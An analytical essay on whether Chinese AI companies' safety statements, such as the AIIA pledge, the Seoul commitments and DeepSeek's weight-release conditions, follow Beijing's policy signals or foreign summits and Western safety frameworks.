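# Summits or Party Signals: What Drives the Safety Statements of Chinese AI Companies

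## The companies, the officials and the kinds of safety statement

Since late 2023, Chinese AI companies have signed or published a growing number of texts about the dangers of their own products. A few joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Seventeen signed a domestic equivalent, the AIIA pledge, in December 2024. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the conditions under which it would withhold a model's parameters. All of these are safety statements, meaning public texts or remarks in which a company describes risks from its AI or says what it will do about them. Executives' speeches, stock-market prospectuses and model reports also count.

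Observers disagree about why Chinese AI companies make safety statements. Some think the companies follow cues from Beijing, while others think they respond to foreign summits, the safety policies of Western laboratories and foreign money. The dispute is mostly about frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

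### The developers

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, one of the most downloaded families in the world.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Baidu, China's main search company, makes the Ernie models and the chatbot Ernie Bot.
- ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, makes the chatbot Doubao.
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous abroad with its R1 model in January 2025.
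- Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and has shares listed in Hong Kong.
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up with Alibaba among its backers. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and, according to AKE's *China* (2026), a consultancy briefing, calls it the largest open-weight system yet built.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes chat and video models and has published a prospectus for a stock listing.
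- 01.AI is a Beijing start-up that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded in 2023. It makes the Yi models.

Most of the Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private.

### Who speaks for the Party and the state

A Party signal is a speech, decision or document from the Chinese leadership or a state body that companies read as guidance on what Beijing wants or allows. The most authoritative signals come from Xi Jinping and the Central Committee, the body of senior Communist Party officials whose plenary sessions set the country's direction. These signals also tend to be the least detailed. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Committee called for an AI safety supervision system. Months then passed without clear signs of a government-connected institute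 for AI safety, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct power over developers, because a company must file a generative AI service with it before legally launching the service in China. Companies filed 238 services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. The CAC's place in the hierarchy affects its priorities. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts the agency directly under the Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a more detailed account, placing the CAC under the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and linking it to the Propaganda Department through the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, who is also a deputy head of that department. In both accounts, the CAC is part of the apparatus that controls information.

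The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, while a different agency clears models. MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), steers the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), under which the seventeen companies made their pledge.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, operates under the CAC. It writes technical standards for AI and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures with editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety group in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards.

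Several other bodies can claim a role in AI safety, including the state planning commission, the security ministries and the Foreign Ministry, which speaks for China abroad but cannot direct the others. According to the Asia Society, none of them combines expertise in evaluating frontier risks with authority across their various domains. CnAISDA, a network of institutes that Chinese experts launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not test models, though several of its members do. A company that wanted an official ruling on whether its model was too dangerous to release would struggle to find an official responsible for giving one, so it has to interpret signals instead.

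### How a document without legal force guides a company

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on research by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The Governance Framework is at the voluntary end, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

Officials can quickly turn the framework into binding standards, though. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to do this much faster than the United States would with its own voluntary equivalent. Four months after the first edition, TC260 had drafted a map of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*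 treats the annual editions as the CAC's way of keeping its influence while it holds off on new binding law. However, the standards that Sheehan and Singer could cite as already in force dealt with labels on AI-generated content, not with dangers such as bioweapons. A mandatory standard for AI agents would come closer to such dangers, and Chinese officials had begun drafting one by September 2026, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

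Companies also help to write these texts. TC260 thanked Alibaba and Huawei, among others, in the 2025 edition, and ten of the seventeen pledge signers contributed to the CAC's generative AI standards of March 2025. Company staff have a good idea of what officials want well before publication.

The state also holds powers over companies for other reasons. During the crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group's share listing and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. More recently, provincial authorities have reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leadership. Given this history, the Carnegie researchers think companies that once had wide latitude over frontier safety may now hesitate to depart from norms the Party has only implied. Signals can also bring rewards. The researchers call the government's "AI+" campaign,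 which promotes AI across the economy, a "policy meme". It assigns no tasks, but firms and local officials find it easier to raise resources for anything they can describe in its terms.

### One word, two subjects

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. English statements from Beijing also use both words. In remarks from September 2026 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised both to hold "the bottom line of security" and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

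The larger difficulty is that *anquan* covers two different subjects. Content safety, the older and legally binding sense of AI safety in China, is control over what a model says, including political content. The CAC's March 2025 standards list 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity. TC260 used the same word in its 2025 Governance Framework for a list that includes "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Counting how often a company writes *anquan* does not distinguish the two subjects, even though a developer can do a great deal about content safety while doing nothing about the other kind of risk.

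Technical terms are ambiguous in the same way. The signers of the AIIA pledge promised red-teaming, which to a Western reader suggests experts probing a model for dangerous abilities. Under the March 2025 standards, red-teaming requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, for the listed risks. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, takes the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers now want similar safeguards. China Media Project responds that so many signers worked on the content standards that they probably understood the pledge in the standards' sense. This is a fair point about vocabulary but a weaker one about intent, since a company can help write rules on political speech and still mean something else when it signs a different text. It is safer to classify statements by the harms they name.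 A statement that mentions pathogens, cyberattacks or a model escaping its operators' control concerns frontier risk, whatever term its title uses.

### What a statement costs the company

Any company can say that it takes safety seriously. Outsiders learn more when the company gives something up by speaking. From cheapest to dearest, the main kinds are:

1. A remark. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both talked in public about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, as Tsinghua CISS, a university security institute, records. Talk of this sort commits nobody. Some remarks would be expensive in China, however. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is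 preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese executive who joined that call would be taking a risk.

2. A group pledge. Signers share the wording, and they would share any embarrassment. The AIIA pledge is voluntary, and a large developer might attract more notice by staying out than by joining, in which case signing costs less than nothing. (Most accounts give seventeen signers, the Carnegie paper sixteen.)

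3. A company policy. A safety framework is a company's published document that sets risk levels for its models and the measures each level triggers. It may include a red line, a level at which the company says it will not develop or release a model. The company writes alone here, so outsiders can hold its later conduct against its own words. Vague terms make this cheap again. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judges that even the leading Western frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

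4. A published test result. Rivals, customers and regulators can all use a bad score. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* passes on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis from October 2026: of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, 3.6%, or about 31, had published safety test results. Companies do submit to tests in larger numbers, but CAICT, which runs a regular series with AIIA members, withholds most of the names, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. An anonymous score costs a company about as much as a group pledge.

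5. A withheld release. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US congressional commission on China, describes Chinese AI as organised around open development and rapid deployment. A developer that holds back its weights gives up part of what made it popular. Halfway measures exist: Alibaba and Tencent have released models with weakened abilities for cyberattack, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter lists a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

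DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) introduced to English readers, is hard to place on this scale. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek compares each model with its competitors and assigns it one of three levels in each area of risk. A model that trails the best open models can be released after routine checks. One that matches or beats them but trails the best closed systems needs an extra threat assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model equals or surpasses the best closed systems in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek must document a margin of safety before it publishes the weights. Otherwise it can delay the model, replace it or restrict some abilities. The strictest condition therefore has no effect on DeepSeek's releases until one of its models catches up with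 the best closed systems in a dangerous area.

A company may withhold a model for reasons other than safety. Inc. Russia observes that closed weights could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service. Trivium China has also discussed reported talks about export controls between the Commerce Ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Such controls could change how companies release weights for reasons unrelated to bioweapons.

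### The two explanations as causal claims

Under the Beijing explanation, companies talk about frontier risk because the Party and state bodies signal that they should. If the signals stopped, the companies would go back to talking about content safety, whatever happened at foreign summits.

Under the foreign explanation, Chinese companies make safety statements because of three influences from abroad. The summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and at Seoul gave companies a public occasion and a text to sign. Western laboratories published safety frameworks that an ambitious competitor would want to match. Foreign investors, customers and regulators also ask questions about safety. The regulators do so partly through the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. On this view,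 without these pressures Chinese companies would have kept to content safety, however often Xi spoke about risk.

| | Beijing's signals | Summits and Western frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| When companies speak | Soon after a leader's speech, a Party decision or a new Governance Framework, with many companies speaking at once | Around summits, after Western laboratories publish, or ahead of a foreign launch, share sale or EU deadline |
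| What words they use | Official vocabulary such as "controllable", development paired with security, frontier risk beside content safety, no call to slow down | The vocabulary of the Seoul commitments and Western frameworks: thresholds, red lines, named areas of risk, often with an English version |
| Which companies speak | Those the state can most easily reward or punish, including firms with little business abroad | Those with foreign investors, overseas users or an international listing |

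Cases where the two columns conflict are worth looking for. A company that published red lines while officials were silent on frontier risk would count against the Beijing explanation. So would a company that gave loss of control more weight than official advisers do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority. Evidence against the foreign explanation would be a company with no business abroad that published a detailed frontier policy, or a summit that Chinese companies with many foreign customers ignored.

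Timing alone will often not show whether a summit or a Party signal prompted a statement, because Chinese officials attend the summits too, and a Party signal may draw on foreign ideas. The third explanation is that Chinese experts take up ideas abroad and carry them into official channels, which then pass them to companies as guidance.

A single company can have both motives and also sincerely worry about its models. Carnegie researchers write that Beijing's attention can bring developers state-backed finance and a hearing with policymakers, but can also put off international investors and hurt sales abroad. Moonshot has reason to reassure both Chinese and foreign audiences. It needs the CAC's clearance to serve users at home, and in the summer of 2026, as Lawfare recounts, a White House official accused it of covertly copying American models and the US Treasury Secretary said that sanctions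 were "on the table". Companies going public may have to address both audiences in the same document. Z.ai and MiniMax discussed AI safety in their listing papers, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* notes, and this could reassure both a Chinese regulator and a foreign fund manager.

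## The case that Beijing's signals drive the statements

For a speech in Beijing to end in a company's signature, there has to be some route between the two. The most plausible one has three steps:

1. A Party signal makes a subject safe to discuss. A company that raises loss of control is admitting that its product might be dangerous, which is easier once a leader or a state committee has raised it first.
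2. A state-linked body writes a text and asks companies to sign it.
3. Companies that sign gain standing with the officials who will write and apply the rules for their products.

There is good evidence for the second step and some for the first. The third is mostly inferred from how Chinese regulators have behaved before.

### What officials said about frontier risk

The signals range from Xi's speeches to TC260's technical catalogues. The main ones, by date, are:

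- October 2023. Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. CAICT's *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024) gives the passage on danger: guard against risks, and keep improving the technology's safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. The passage names no particular harm.
- July 2024. The Third Plenum's call was to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in the translation that Carnegie Endowment researchers use. This wording names no harm either.
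- 9 September 2024. TC260 published version 1.0 of the Governance Framework at a forum in the CAC's cybersecurity week, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The committee explains at the start of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* that it wrote the document to implement Xi's initiative.
- April 2025. At a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, Xi warned that AI could bring "unprecedented risks and challenges".
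- 15 September 2025. In version 2.0, TC260 wrote that AI might one day start "self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power" and compete with humanity for control. The English wording comes from Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily.
- 17 July 2026. Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The phrase is in the official readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).
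- September 2026. By 10 September the CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of AI in biology, and by 23 September TC260 had released version 3.0, going by the dates of Concordia AI's briefs.

In Xi's 2023 initiative, controllability is a quality that good technology should have, but by 2025 TC260 was describing loss of control as a risk to humanity. Version 1.0 already had provisions on preventing loss of human control, which a researcher at a state security-testing centre singled out in a commentary summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In version 2.0, TC260 made prevention a governing principle and added an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control and requires that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Sheehan and Singer note that the committee also suggested hardware-style remedies for extreme situations, such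 as circuit breakers and "one-click control".

Xi began using the phrase "loss of control" (失控) about AI later than his technical committees did. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identifies his July 2026 speech as the first known instance. In January 2026 he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. The Foreign Ministry's English readout of the July speech omits the phrase and keeps only the milder line about human control.

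This order fits poorly with the simplest version of the Beijing explanation, in which everyone below the leader repeats what he says. TC260 was writing about loss of human control over AI 22 months before Xi is known to have raised it. He may have raised it earlier in private, since outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions. Still, when companies signed the AIIA pledge in December 2024, he had made no public remark on loss of control for them to follow. They had general encouragement from top leaders to take AI safety seriously, and a technical catalogue that listed frontier risks among many others.

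That was probably enough to make the subject safe to discuss. CAICT opened its risk report, published the same month as the pledge, by citing Xi's initiative. Citing the leader is routine in Chinese official writing and reveals little about motive, and the same foreword credits international efforts and the experience of other economies. But the citation does show how the pledge's organisers wanted officials to see their work. Singer argues that an idea in Chinese policy needs traceable Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy, and that China often launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" before joining the international equivalent. On this reading, a signal from Xi lets companies discuss a danger without appearing to take instruction from foreigners.

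It is less clear which danger the leadership has in mind. Arcesati points out that "controllable" has variously meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers use the term, meaning whether an AI system's goals match those of its makers. A company that repeats the word "controllable" may be repeating any of these meanings.

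### How CAICT organised the AIIA pledge

The evidence is strongest at the second step, because CAICT ran the AIIA pledge from beginning to end. It announced the text through the AIIA, and Concordia AI dates the companies' endorsement to 24 December 2024. The pledge is formally industry self-regulation, but Singer thinks MIIT's implicit backing gives it weight that a Western industry pledge would lack, since Chinese industry initiatives usually stay close to government priorities.

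China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with the names of the seventeen. Nine develop well-known general models: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud unit, Volcano Engine. (An unofficial English translation renders DeepSeek's legal name as "DeepQuest", so a search for the company finds nothing.) The others are a more varied group:

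- iFlytek, known for speech recognition
- SenseTime and Megvii, known for face recognition
- Fourth Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses
- Ant Group, the payments company
- 360, a computer security company
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned

This second group is useful evidence for the Beijing explanation. A state telecoms operator or a face-recognition company is under little pressure to match Anthropic's safety policy, but it has good reason to sign when an alliance under its own ministry asks it to.

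CAICT then asked signers to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had carried out the pledge, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation. The request also cited two American safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged signers to share their own methods for evaluating risk. Supporters of either explanation can use this request, because it came from a state-linked body but held up American companies as examples.

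MIIT was also preparing its own standards. In December 2024 it set up a technical committee on AI standards with a working group on safety and governance. By 27 March 2025 the committee had drafted a plan for standards on topics such as interpretability, risk classification and the safety of AI agents, to be ready in two to three years. A company that told CAICT about its practices early had some chance of seeing them included in those standards. The third step therefore looks plausible here, although there is no record that any signer reasoned this way.

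### The renewal of July 2025 and DeepSeek

CAICT released a revised text on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a session that CnAISDA hosted. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, led the release, joined by representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government-affiliated think tank. The new version adds a commitment to international cooperation and puts slightly more emphasis on the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

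State backing was more visible than it had been in December. An official from the state planning commission told the session that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed the government's support. Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. By then, the organiser of the companies' pledge was discussing specific frontier risks.

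DeepSeek's part in the renewal is in dispute. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that some key stakeholders, DeepSeek above all, were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. If DeepSeek had dropped out seven months after signing, that would count against the Beijing explanation, which implies that a company under such close official attention should be among the last to leave. A reader commenting under the article called its account "highly misleading", saying that the second document was the AIIA's work plan for future tasks, so companies had not yet signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first pledge.

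CAICT's text supports the reader on the main point. In CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the members of CnAISDA launch the commitments, and the founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. In its announcement, CAICT lists no companies and promises only to work with "signatory companies" on carrying out the framework, through disclosure and testing. But "work plan" is a poor description, because the document consists of seven commitments in the same form as the December pledge, and its sponsors call them a code of conduct.

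CAICT and the AIIA also opened a website for the commitments. Concordia AI reported at the time that the site listed five new signers alongside the original seventeen: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. It also found summaries of 43 practices for implementing the six commitments. The July text has seven commitments, so the website seems to follow the December pledge, though Concordia AI counts the new signers as part of the July update. DeepSeek is on the list either way, because it was one of the original seventeen.

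The reader's other claim, that DeepSeek disclosed how it kept the first pledge, is harder to confirm. Concordia AI judged the summaries generic and found little in them about individual companies. Elmgren and colleagues do not say in their article which list they checked. On this evidence DeepSeek did not withdraw, and its "absence" should not count for or against either explanation.

The July release shows that the institutes control the wording. A group of them changed the promise, and CAICT then undertook to help the companies keep it, with no reported action by the companies. This fits well with the view that Beijing's signals drive the statements. It also makes the July text poor evidence of what any company believes about frontier risk.

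### Two precedents

Chinese technology companies have made voluntary promises under official influence before, and on at least two occasions the outcome is known.

The AIIA organised the first set of promises, in December 2024. According to Singer, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials issued recommendations and wrote an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge in 2019 and 2020. These became the foundation for China's March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and January 2023 rules on deepfakes. Companies that remember this have reason to treat an AIIA pledge as an early draft of the law. If the December 2024 promises also took about three years to become binding, they would do so around the end of 2027, roughly when MIIT's committee expects to finish its first standards.

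The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Party had its own reason for wanting the regulations, which the CAC wrote. The Party feared that algorithms would replace officially approved news with whatever users liked. The pledge may have shown companies what was coming without doing much to bring it about. Both sets of rules also concerned information, the field in which the Party has always been quickest to legislate.

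The second precedent is "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality that Xi was promoting in 2021 and that put technology fortunes under scrutiny. Tencent had already set aside 50 billion yuan for social projects in April. In August, a day after Xi chaired a meeting on common prosperity, it announced another 50 billion. About two weeks later Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025, more than five times the antitrust fine that regulators had imposed on it that spring. No law required either company to pay. The sums show how much money large Chinese companies will commit to be seen supporting a theme that matters to the leadership.

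The AIIA pledge is not the same behaviour as in 2021 on a smaller scale. Companies faced a concrete threat in 2021 because the crackdown on technology companies was under way, and officials have made no comparable threat over frontier risk. The 2021 case shows that companies respond to the Party when they are frightened, but it doesn't show whether they respond the same way to a hint in a standards document.

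### Tight control when China feels strong

In their Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan offer a theory of when Beijing's signals get stronger. China's leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, and they tighten control when they feel strong. A good economy also favors tighter control, because the country can more easily absorb the effects of a crackdown. Singer and Sheehan divide recent history into four periods.

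| Period | Technology and economy | Policy towards AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China sees itself as catching up; growth is around 6.5% | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Many in the Party believe China has caught up; growth reaches 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations, and rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT exposes a gap; growth falls to 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules and no national AI law |
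| Since early 2025 | DeepSeek restores confidence, but the economy stays weak | Promotion of AI alongside closer oversight |

The rules on generative AI show how the third period worked. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version of July 2023 adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Companies can therefore shape rules when officials want growth, which is one reason for them to stay on good terms with those officials.

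Applied to safety statements, the theory predicts that companies will hear more about risk from officials, and say more themselves, as Chinese models approach the frontier. This is broadly what happened in 2025 and 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing in DigiChina's forum, explains the shift differently. She says officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. In her view, now that the models are close to the best, Beijing wants to be a credible global leader, which requires engaging with foreign concerns. If she is right, Party signals are themselves partly a response to foreign opinion.

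The AIIA pledge fits the cycle less well. The companies signed in December 2024, at the end of a period that Singer and Sheehan describe as relatively permissive and some weeks before DeepSeek's R1 model restored official confidence. But they note that Chinese AI had regained momentum by then, so the pledge may have come as the cycle was turning.

A bigger problem is that the Party's two recent rounds of control had nothing to do with biological weapons or models that evade their operators. The crackdown that began in 2020 was about information, monopoly and wealth. The tighter measures of 2025 included labels on AI-generated content, a plan for digital identity cards, and restrictions on DeepSeek, some of whose staff reportedly had to surrender their passports. A new round of control could easily produce more statements about content safety and make companies more reluctant to discuss what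 their models can do, especially if officials began to regard that information as a state secret.

### A leadership that puts growth first

The Beijing explanation also has to account for the fact that the same leaders who warn about AI want companies to build it faster. TC260 gave "equal emphasis" to development and security in version 1.0 of its framework, but its next principle was that China should "prioritize the innovative development of AI". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned the World Economic Forum about reckless competition, but he also justified speed by saying that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

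Other official texts contain very little about AI safety. The premier's Government Work Report of March 2025 mentioned large models and the "AI+" campaign but not AI safety, although an official who helped to draft it raised the subject at a press conference. The national legislature committed only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI that year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) records that the State Council's plan for 2025 did refer to legislation, but for the "healthy development" of AI. Xi's July 2026 speech gave risk more attention than usual but still put it second, after openness and innovation.

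Most China specialists read these priorities the same way. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers, in a paper on CnAISDA, think Beijing supports the association mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home is innovation for growth. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Beijing gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", though they think its detailed work on countermeasures may be giving substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk.

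Beijing could be driving the companies' safety statements even though its signals are mixed, and the mixed signals might explain why the statements are so mild. The Seoul commitments are built around thresholds of unacceptable risk, and the AIIA pledge has no equivalent. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI and had left its earlier crackdown behind. A company following cues from Beijing in 2024 would therefore promise safety teams and tests, but not promise to stop at a red line. Beijing's support for safety measures still had visible limits in September 2026, when state media attacked American executives for proposing a slower pace.

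Signals this broad can justify almost anything. A company that publishes a detailed safety policy can cite Xi on human control, and one that publishes nothing and releases its weights can cite him on open source. If both are following Beijing, its signals don't explain why they differ. The signals explain why safety became an acceptable subject, and why seventeen companies signed the same text, better than they explain what any one company does on its own.

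Moonshot was not among the pledge's seventeen signers in December 2024, or the five companies that had joined by July 2025. A year later it launched Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference where Xi spoke, and the introduction to DigiChina's forum calls the timing "seemingly coordinated". If officials helped to arrange it, staying out of the pledge had not hurt Moonshot much. Its models need clearance from the CAC, a rival regulator to MIIT, and it is not obvious that standing with MIIT's think tank helps much there.

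The case for the third step could become stronger. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more pre-release testing of models and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release. If she is right, DeepSeek may have set its release conditions of December 2026 to get ahead of a rule it expects, or to influence how officials write it, much as the AIIA's members did with their first pledge.

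## The case that summits and Western safety frameworks drive them

As part of the Seoul commitments in May 2024, Zhipu promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the model's severe risks to a tolerable level. CAICT did not yet have a domestic pledge for Zhipu to sign, and the Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision came two months later. Xi's initiative of October 2023 had encouraged safety in general terms but contained nothing like a company red line.

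A summit invitation can prompt a statement like Zhipu's because it comes with a date, so the company has to settle a question it could otherwise put off. The organisers supply a finished text, so the company does not have to draft a promise or decide how strict to make it. Signing also raises the company's standing abroad. A headline such as the South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* helps a Beijing start-up more than it would help Alibaba, which foreign customers already know.

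Western laboratories' safety frameworks could have a similar effect without any summit, because they too give a competitor a text to copy.

### Two Chinese companies at Bletchley

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists five confirmed Chinese attendees: the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Alibaba and Tencent. The list includes 40 companies and industry bodies, but none of the three Chinese companies that later signed the Seoul commitments.

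Most of the recorded remarks came from the government. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, he cited Xi's initiative, called for AI to remain under human control and asked for developing countries to have more say. The initiative, then two weeks old, also includes a demand for human control, so at least part of his message came from Beijing's existing position. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU.

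Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a session on unpredictable advances in AI. According to the summary of his session in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release, a point that matters a great deal to Chinese developers. Participants in another session, on scaling up models responsibly, concluded that companies needed to have safety policies in place "in months, not years". Leading developers had already outlined their policies for the summit, according to the UK government's event page.

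Alibaba and Tencent therefore had a good opportunity to learn what foreign governments wanted from AI companies, but there is no sign that they responded. The chairs' summaries attribute no remarks to individual companies, and Concordia AI, whose chief executive was there, reported none from either company. Their access may also have been limited. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, saying of some sessions that "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

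Concordia AI also wrote that American companies had by then made specific commitments on matters such as red-teaming, while Chinese companies preferred general statements on ethics and governance. But the AIIA was already moving towards something more specific. It had announced a committee on safety governance in September 2023 and a project on aligning AI with human values on 8 October. Both came before the Bletchley summit opened, so the summit can't have started this work, though preparations for it were public by then and may have encouraged the work.

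### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but they are much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's call for research and dialogue. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. In practice a signatory has to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
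2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close its models are to them.
3. Say how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. Continue developing or deploying a model only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is sufficient, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
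5. Assign staff and resources to all this, and report publicly on how it is going. The company may hold back details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This is the easiest promise to check, because it depends only on whether a company has published such a document.

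Under the text, signatories should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, their home governments, meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Zhipu could therefore sign without putting a foreign authority above Beijing. If Zhipu took the clause seriously, though, it would need a Chinese agency to advise on frontier thresholds, and no agency clearly has that job.

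The commitments also cover only frontier AI, which they define as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models trail the best could argue that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to publish. Zhipu could reasonably have argued this in 2024, but the argument gets weaker as Chinese models catch up.

### Who signed and who stayed away

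Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The Chinese government made no commitment of its own there. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU but not China, which may simply not have been invited to the leaders' session. The next day, ministers issued a statement in which governments set out to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The law firm Freshfields counts 27 countries and the EU behind it, again without China.

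Zhipu signed at Seoul although the Chinese government did not, whereas at Bletchley the government had signed and Chinese companies had been silent. Zhipu's signature is the best single piece of evidence that foreign influence can produce a safety statement without a public lead from Beijing, though the company may have asked for approval in private.

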